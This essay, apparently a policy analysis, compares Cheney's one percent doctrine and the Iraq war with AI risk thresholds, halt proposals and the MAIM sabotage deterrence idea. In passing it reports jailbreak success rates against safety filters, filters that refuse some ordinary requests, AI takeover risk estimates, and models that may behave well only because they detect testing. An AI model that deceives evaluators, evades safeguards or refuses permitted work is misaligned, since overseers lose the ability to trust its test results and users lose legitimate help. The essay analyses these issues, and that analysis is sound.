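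*Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (John Q, 2004), by the economist John Quiggin, argues that people who estimate the results of a poorly understood project are too optimistic, because they leave things out and surprises are mostly unpleasant. Quiggin thought this applied much more to a war than to a few more months of inspections, which gave another reason to wait. One reader objected that Bush had seen leaving Saddam alone as the more uncertain choice. Another replied that a government can later reverse a decision to wait, but not a decision to start a war.

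Keeping options open is worthwhile only if the government learns something. Feaver doubted that it would have in Iraq, writing that even another year of inspections "would have left us groping in the dark". He was right that inspectors could not have settled the question, but they could have improved the estimate of the odds. In March 2003 Feaver had thought six more weeks would be a good compromise.

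Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a rule much like Cheney's in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, but they apply it to far fewer dangers. They write that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They define ruin as harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed, such as human extinction. Someone who keeps accepting small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined. For example, taking a one in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times gives a 63 percent chance of ruin overall. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local.

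A terrorist bomb in one city would be horrifying but wouldn't end humanity, so on this view governments should apply the ordinary test to it. An engineered pandemic might belong in the other category, and so might a preventive war that could lead to a large nuclear exchange. Taleb and colleagues direct their rule at people who propose a dangerous action, so it would forbid such a war unless its advocates could show it was safe, but it wouldn't forbid posting guards at reactors.

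This rule is weak because it treats ruin as infinitely bad. If fighting and not fighting each carry some tiny chance of ending civilisation, both have infinite expected harm, and the rule, like Cheney's, gives no reason to choose one over the other. Taleb and colleagues limit the problem by counting only "genuine" risks and treating ordinary natural variations as having practically no chance of causing ruin. But somebody still has to decide which risks are genuine, and people arguing about a war are likely to disagree mainly about that.

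### Stating the odds and checking the plan

The ordinary test needs somebody to state a probability, but intelligence analysts have usually preferred words such as "likely". They often say that numbers would mislead decision-makers by seeming too exact. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in experiments on national security professionals, published in 2017. Professionals who were given a number were less willing to support risky action, and more interested in gathering information, than those who were given a vague phrase. But when they had to estimate the chances themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters. The second finding is the relevant one for Cheney's one percent, because he supplied the number himself.

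Jeffrey Friedman and other colleagues also studied almost 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They found in 2018 that rounding the forecasts into a few broad categories, like those in intelligence reports, made them less accurate. This suggests that officials should ask for a number, or at least a range, when analysts judge questions such as whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a one percent chance of nuclear terrorism from a 0.1 percent chance, because the tournament asked only questions that would be settled fairly soon.

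Stern and Wiener also want experts from outside the agency proposing a security measure to review the whole plan in advance, perhaps at the National Security Council, and to check later which forecasts were wrong. When an American agency proposes a major health or environmental regulation, it already has to analyse the benefits, costs and side effects, and a White House office can send the proposal back if the analysis is poor. Ronald Reagan set up this review in 1981, and later presidents of both parties kept it. Stern and Wiener could find nothing similar for counterterrorism or war.

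Terrorists won't wait for the review, but Stern and Wiener argue that a hasty measure can do more harm than a delay. They add that officials can analyse likely situations in advance and update the work in an emergency. The review should be short when a decision is urgent and thorough when a mistake would have very serious consequences. For a lead like the one about Mahmood, which Tenet went to Pakistan to pursue the next day, officials might need to spend an hour considering what could go wrong. Iraq was not that kind of emergency, since Bush and Blair themselves stressed that they had spent months on diplomacy first.

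Secrecy is a harder problem. Stern and Wiener would allow classified reviews and keep the courts out of them, although they think some openness would improve the reviews. They concede that such reviews might already exist in secret but doubt it, because official inquiries with access to classified documents reported none. They also don't want the analysis to bind the government, because an enemy who knew that the United States would never act below some probability could exploit that knowledge.

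Reviewers in 2002 would have started from the same mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as everyone else. They could still have asked questions that didn't depend on whether the weapons existed: what would happen after Baghdad fell, how many troops an occupation needed, and who would guard the explosives that the inspectors had sealed.

But an office that works for the president may struggle to tell him that a war he wants isn't worth fighting. Stern and Wiener point out that this kind of analysis first flourished at the Pentagon, under Robert McNamara in the 1960s, and McNamara's analysts did not keep the United States out of Vietnam. Sending each review to the intelligence committees in Congress, which already read classified estimates, would at least let people outside the White House see whether the president had ignored it.

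## Do thresholds for action on AI repeat the mistake?

The thresholds that AI developers set for themselves mostly avoid Cheney's mistake, because an unconfirmed danger triggers only fairly modest measures that a company can later withdraw. Halting advanced AI would be a much bigger step. But many people who propose a halt think the chance of catastrophe is far above one percent, so the dispute is largely about whether a halt would work and what harm it would do.

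### From a non-zero chance to one in ten

Some arguments about AI do start from a small chance of catastrophe. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the chance isn't zero. They argue that, given the stakes, the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige governments to regulate AI development. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that uncertainty doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes, but that they should also weigh the benefits.

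A non-zero chance is an even lower threshold than one percent. But neither work tells governments to respond as if extinction were certain, and "regulate" could mean anything from a safety test to a ban. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes people who go further and think even a one in ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium.

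One in ten is now a common estimate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. In November Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in control and people would be unable to stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling this "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that days later he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

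| Who | Chance | Of what | Within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | One year |
| Christiano | About 50% at full speed | AI takeover | Three years |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | No date given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date given |

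These people are estimating different events, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Their estimates also have little basis. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that forecasters have only their feelings to go on, because they have no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to low estimates, including the view of Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

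Even a one percent chance of human extinction, though, is a very large risk. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected loss is 82 million lives. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Chauncey Starr, a founder of nuclear risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year for every 10,000 people. A one percent chance of extinction each year would expose each person to 100 times that risk.

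That still doesn't settle what a government should do, and people with similar estimates have chosen very different responses. Amodei runs a company that builds the technology. Christiano wants a limited pause. In many of Bostrom's calculations, a risk well above 25 percent would be acceptable. In terms of the ordinary test, they disagree less about p, the chance of catastrophe, than about how much of the risk a measure would remove and what harm it would do.

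### What a suspicion triggers at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stricter than those it had used before. The company had decided that it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that the model could do so.

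In form, this is very close to the strongest reading of Cheney's rule, because Anthropic responded to a possible danger with the measures it had planned for a confirmed one. But the measures were tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous answers, and the company said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

The drawbacks were also modest. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of the filters, which cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's refusals from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The filters also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run it by about 24 percent. Some of the extra refusals presumably affect honest researchers, so the filters could slow work on vaccines a little.

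Suppose that such protections cost one billion dollars a year, including the harm from mistaken refusals, and halve the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic that would do 10 trillion dollars of damage. They are worth having if the yearly chance of that pandemic is above

1 billion ÷ (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.02 percent

The figures are invented, but they show why "we can't rule it out" may be enough reason to use a filter, even though it would be a terrible reason to start a war.

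Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use existing kinds of weapon. The higher one covers new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to recruit.

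Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models past the lower threshold. It will extend protections of that strength to more uses of models past the higher one, and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. It has treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

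Each of these thresholds has its own response, which avoids Cheney's error of using one number for everything. Their main weakness is that Anthropic can change them. In May 2026 it revised the higher threshold to match the threat it had in mind more closely, which may well have been an improvement. It had made a larger change in February. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that some of those commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

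Its reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That could be true, but a company that didn't want to stop would say the same thing. A voluntary threshold seems more likely to be abandoned when obeying it becomes expensive than to produce an overreaction like Iraq.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to developers setting these limits at all. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have cited an arms race with China and speculative dangers to take over decisions about acceptable risk that should belong to the public. Starr thought an expert's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. Cheney's rule also had the defect of excluding the public, since he announced it in a closed meeting and nobody outside could challenge the number.

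### What outside reviewers could see

Outsiders can at least check some of Anthropic's reasoning. In October 2026, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's case that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims that people didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

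These conclusions are compatible. A weapons inspector can think a country probably has no weapons and still admit the search might have missed some.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version of the report. The public version of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq also sounded more certain than the classified one, though about danger rather than safety.

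METR got more access for its next reviews, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In February it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

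ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the same day that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. Under the July policy, a doubled pace of progress is one sign of dangerous automation if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Even then, the company plans to do more security research, keep fuller records of its AI development and run more alignment tests, but it doesn't promise to pause.

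Secrecy limited this check too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge for themselves whether METR's published conclusions were right.

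### What would set off a halt

A ban on advanced AI would respond to the overall danger, not to a particular model's test result. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban that also covers the necessary computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms.

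| | Anthropic's safeguards | A global ban | Invading Iraq |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets it off? | A model might help someone make a weapon | The overall danger seems too great | Iraq might have WMD and share them |
| What follows? | Filters, access checks, tighter security | Countries stop development and monitor computing sites | War and occupation |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, fairly easily | Yes, though not the deaths that AI could have prevented | No |
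| What harm may it do? | Blocked research, higher costs | Lost benefits, concentrated power, secret projects, conflict | Mass deaths, more terrorism |
| Who checks? | The company and reviewers it admits | An international body, if countries create one | UN inspectors, whom the invaders did not wait for |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on a small chance, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But Cheney claimed to be just as sure about Saddam's weapons before the Iraq war, and someone who feels certain has little reason to examine what happens if he is wrong. Still, a ban could be right even if they have greatly overestimated the danger, as long as the real risk is large and the ban would remove enough of it.

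The *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers. That is more reasonable than putting it on Iraq, because developers are proposing to create the danger and can hand over their models for testing. However, nobody has agreed on what evidence would produce a scientific consensus, so developers, like Iraq, have no clear way to meet the burden, and a ban could become permanent by default.

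Christiano's proposal has a clearer end point. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least months, perhaps six to twelve. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Outsiders could test whether a company had fixed its security. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

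### The harm a halt could do

Bostrom makes the boldest case that delay is dangerous. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

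(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so it is worth launching unless x is above about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

This model compares launching now with never launching, but most supporters of a halt would prefer to wait until launching is safer. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually months or a few years, though it can be much longer if the risk is high and safety improves slowly. He generally favours moving quickly until developers can build the technology, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

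His own figures can support a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.76 percent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths immediately, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of killing everyone by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. His simplified model gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so the risk would have to fall by more, a little over two points if it starts at 10 percent. Either reduction seems possible if researchers use the year well, but a year without useful safety work would only mean more deaths.

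Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, and he notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile once those people count. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's case for acceleration "abhorrent". In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic wrote that its framework obviously shouldn't guide society's decisions. The reply was that voters and governments usually consider even fewer people, since they care little about foreigners. That may describe how governments behave, but it doesn't show how they should choose when everyone's life is at risk. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

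A halt could also concentrate power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. They think such limits would be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and would leave a few companies or governments in control, so one failure could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by helping people find and fix software flaws faster. Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less public oversight, and that enforcing a ban might require a powerful surveillance apparatus.

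Supporters of a halt can answer that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector, and that if nobody could control it, people would have no power left to share. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but a much weaker one if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. Better defences also help most against people misusing AI, and would help less against a system that could outwit the people running them.

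The third danger is that careful developers stop and careless ones continue. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not binding itself unilaterally, and Bostrom warns that work could move underground or to less cooperative countries. Christiano counters that if a rival can steal the latest methods, improving them now also helps the rival, and a country that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to that rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think a race makes no sense at all, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it.

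Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks coordination is easier than it looks. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could slow AI down if they agreed. Getting these rivals to agree might still be hard, and their successors would have to keep the agreement.

Calling for a halt too early could also lose people's trust. Bostrom points out that if warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next warning. Iraq had this effect on the British debate about Syria in 2013. People who name a year for the catastrophe run a greater risk of this than those who say what evidence would change their minds.

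### How far the comparison holds

A mistaken limit on AI would usually do far less immediate harm than a mistaken invasion. If a government orders a domestic company to delay a model that turns out to be safe, customers and patients lose some benefits and investors lose money, but the government can then lift the order. Holding back on AI also usually keeps more options open than going ahead, as waiting did with Iraq, because a company can build a model later but nobody can recall one after thieves have copied it. This is some reason to accept a lower threshold for delaying a dangerous model than for attacking a country.

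AI is also easier to inspect. Researchers can question a released model thousands of times and repeat one another's experiments, but nobody could test Saddam's intentions that way. An AI developer can let reviewers see its internal records, and countries could agree on tests before anyone builds the next model.

But a model may behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If critics treat bad test results as proof of danger and good ones as proof of deception, no result can count in a developer's favour, just as no answer could count in Iraq's. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how often a test catches models they have deliberately made deceptive. Even if the test misses half of them, a pass is then some evidence of safety, as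 a fruitless search in Iraq was some evidence that it had no weapons.

The comparison with Iraq is weakest for voluntary safeguards and domestic rules, which companies and courts can enforce without an army. It is stronger for a global ban, because some governments may refuse to join or may cheat. If other governments were prepared to enforce the ban by attacking, then before anyone adopted it, the ordinary test would have to include the harm from those attacks and the chance that the intelligence about a secret project was wrong.

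## Could fear of AI lead governments to strike first or overreact?

A government that feared a rival's AI project could attack the project before it succeeded, which would be a preventive war or something close to one. Researchers who have studied the question mostly think such a war is unlikely, partly because the obvious targets belong to countries with nuclear weapons. Overreacting to an AI disaster may be easier, because many responses would not risk a nuclear war.

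### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that governments will sabotage one another's AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other would destroy it in return.

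"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The paper therefore predicts that other governments will try to disable the project before it produces a superintelligence.

The clearest trigger they give is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take one year, and other countries might never catch up.

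Governments would begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb data centres or go to war more widely. Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a fairly stable stalemate because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. A government that expects its project to fail has little reason to race for dominance. The hope is that the stalemate will last long enough for countries to agree on inspections. Meanwhile, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities.

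Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposed MAIM, sets no one percent threshold for sabotage. It says a country should expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the most nervous rival sets the threshold. The paper also praises the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. It recommends that governments apply a similar limit before they start a recursion, in which AI develops better AI without human help. A government that applied this limit to a rival's project would be using a threshold about 3,000 times lower than Cheney's, and could justify sabotaging almost any advanced AI.

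They cite two precedents. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases are better evidence that governments consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop it from getting a bomb.

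### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM requires governments to know how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of a false positive, in which American officials see China stockpiling AI chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In its example of a false negative, they count the chips correctly but miss a better way of designing models. Something similar happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

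The chips in the first example are a lot like Iraq's aluminium tubes, whose purpose analysts got wrong.

Even with perfect information, a government might not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step clearly justifies an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the AI safety institute Yudkowsky co-founded, also finds the plan circular. Governments are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

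MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2023, when he wrote that countries that signed a moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. An early line is easier to monitor but further from the danger, so an attack on a project that crossed it would be more likely to hit something harmless.

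Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to notice and respond. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and although the threshold is unclear, no country seems eager to test it.

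The comparison with cyberattacks isn't very reassuring. Nobody shuts down a country's power grid as part of ordinary business, but AI companies automate their research gradually, so a country could cross a vague line without meaning to. Hendrycks and Khoja say the country would then learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far. That might work if the country understood the message and didn't mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

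"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if a rival fortifies its data centres and refuses inspections despite earlier warnings, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This is worrying because American officials drew much the same conclusion when Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors, though by then he had almost nothing to hide. He seems to have resented the inspections as an insult to Iraq's sovereignty and wanted his neighbours to think he might still have weapons. A government that fortifies a data centre may be planning to dominate the world, but it may also be worried about thieves, or about the sabotage that rivals would threaten under the paper's proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

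### Delay and retaliation

MIRI doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the MIRI author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

Striking first could also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would be taking an enormous risk even without firing a missile. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had warned in 2025 that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing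 "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains with a little game theory why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from acting itself. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 for the strike to be worthwhile when it has a 90 percent chance of working, and 9,100 when it has a 10 percent chance. Cold War governments hid missiles in submarines, which kept π low and made it safe to wait.

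According to this model, waiting is less safe in an AI race. A country that finishes second cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates it completely. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM never depended on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which a state disrupts a dangerous project whether or not it has been attacked first. For the same reason, they say, it doesn't matter if the victim can't identify the saboteur. This answers several objections, but it removes most of MAIM's resemblance to mutual assured destruction. As Mazarr says, the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM makes striking first the normal response. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "preemption", as the White House did in 2002, though it is preventive because the feared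 weapon doesn't exist yet.

MAIM's proponents have a better reply to the charge that it is dangerous. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted their proposals. That is probably right, and agreed inspections and clearer warnings would help in any race, but their argument doesn't show that threatening sabotage would also help.

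Under the ordinary test, the risk of war worth accepting depends on how bad the feared catastrophe would be. Suppose a rival's project has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and sabotage would cut that to 8 percent. If the catastrophe would be about as bad as a nuclear war, sabotage is worthwhile only if it has less than a 2 percent chance of starting one. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people and a nuclear war would kill one billion, the limit rises to about 16 percent. Leaders who expected extinction could therefore accept a risk of nuclear war that other leaders would find insane.

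### What leaders believe

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most important mental tasks as well as people can. The contributors disagree about where the danger lies.

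The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can really do. A leader might attack because he thinks a rival's AGI is about to make his country's nuclear weapons useless, even if that is impossible. James Fearon, another contributor, thinks it is more or less impossible, because the country could move its weapons and use decoys, and the rival could never rehearse a strike on them. But even if Fearon is right, a leader who doesn't believe him might still attack, just as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 in the mistaken belief that it had weapons of mass destruction.

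For now, governments may be unlikely to strike first because they don't take superintelligence seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) suggests that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. That could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Karl Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would rather spy on American laboratories than attack them.

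RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely, but relatively more likely if a country was trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent another country from gaining one. This finding fits poorly with MAIM, which is mainly about countries that are behind attacking the leader. A country that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, and might expect to win easily. Still, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

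If belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely, warning leaders about it could be dangerous. The newsletter Import AI describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. Keeping leaders ignorant seems worse, since they would fail to prepare for real dangers. Karl Mueller advises only that a country that is ahead in AI avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, because doing so attracts investors.

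Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what capabilities anyone else has. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. She thinks that reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly could be safer than a long, secretive approach, and that AGI might then help leaders predict how their rivals would react.

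Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, blames the AI race for this risk. Companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and a government that thinks it has only weeks left to act may strike on incomplete information. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a conflict before people can step in.

Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how capable their rivals' models are and how much computing power they use, but racing gives everyone a reason to hide this information. Brundage also wants more openness and proposes checking that countries follow common safety standards, partly by tracking chips. He notes that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown why they needed one.

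### Averting an attack

Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three groups:

| Approach | What a government does | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect and preempt | Hides, fortifies and duplicates its AI facilities, or attacks the rival's forces first | It costs a lot in advance, and attacking first could start a war |
| Threaten and respond | Promises to retaliate | The rival may not believe it, or may expect to stay anonymous |
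| Reassure and reward | Shares technology, opens its projects to view or leaves them vulnerable | The rival may not trust it to keep its word |

Some of these measures conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that countries leave their data centres exposed to reassure rivals, but a country that does this can't also make them as safe as possible.

RAND's later proposals rely much more on resilience. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses its facilities and strengthens systems such as power grids and hospitals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues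 that the United States could also calm its rivals by making believable commitments not to crush them. This would be difficult if its rivals were already sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it, but easier if they were only worried about that.

Mazarr is optimistic partly because he thinks superintelligence will come in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to attack. He may be wrong, but sturdier power grids and hospitals would be useful anyway, and building them is unlikely to start a war. They can therefore be worth building even if the chance of an attack is small.

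### After an AI disaster

Mazarr expects the first serious AI dangers to be separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to create a pathogen or a model causing harm by itself. Bombing another country's data centres would do nothing about most of these, just as invading Iraq did nothing about the people who had carried out the September 11 attacks.

In July 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, used the Iraq war to think about how governments might respond to such an incident. Before September 11, he argued, the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one faction among several around Bush, who had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy. The attacks had nothing to do with Iraq, but they seemed to support the faction's general outlook that rogue states were a threat and America should use its power. The faction became dominant and got a war the public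 had not been asking for, which led to a disastrous occupation.

Shlegeris thinks a large AI disaster could have similar effects, even if it came nowhere near killing everyone. If someone used AI to kill thousands of people, for example, people who mainly worry about AI taking over might gain influence, then choose bad policies or carry them out terribly. Shlegeris works on the risk of AI takeover himself, so he is warning about people who share his concern.
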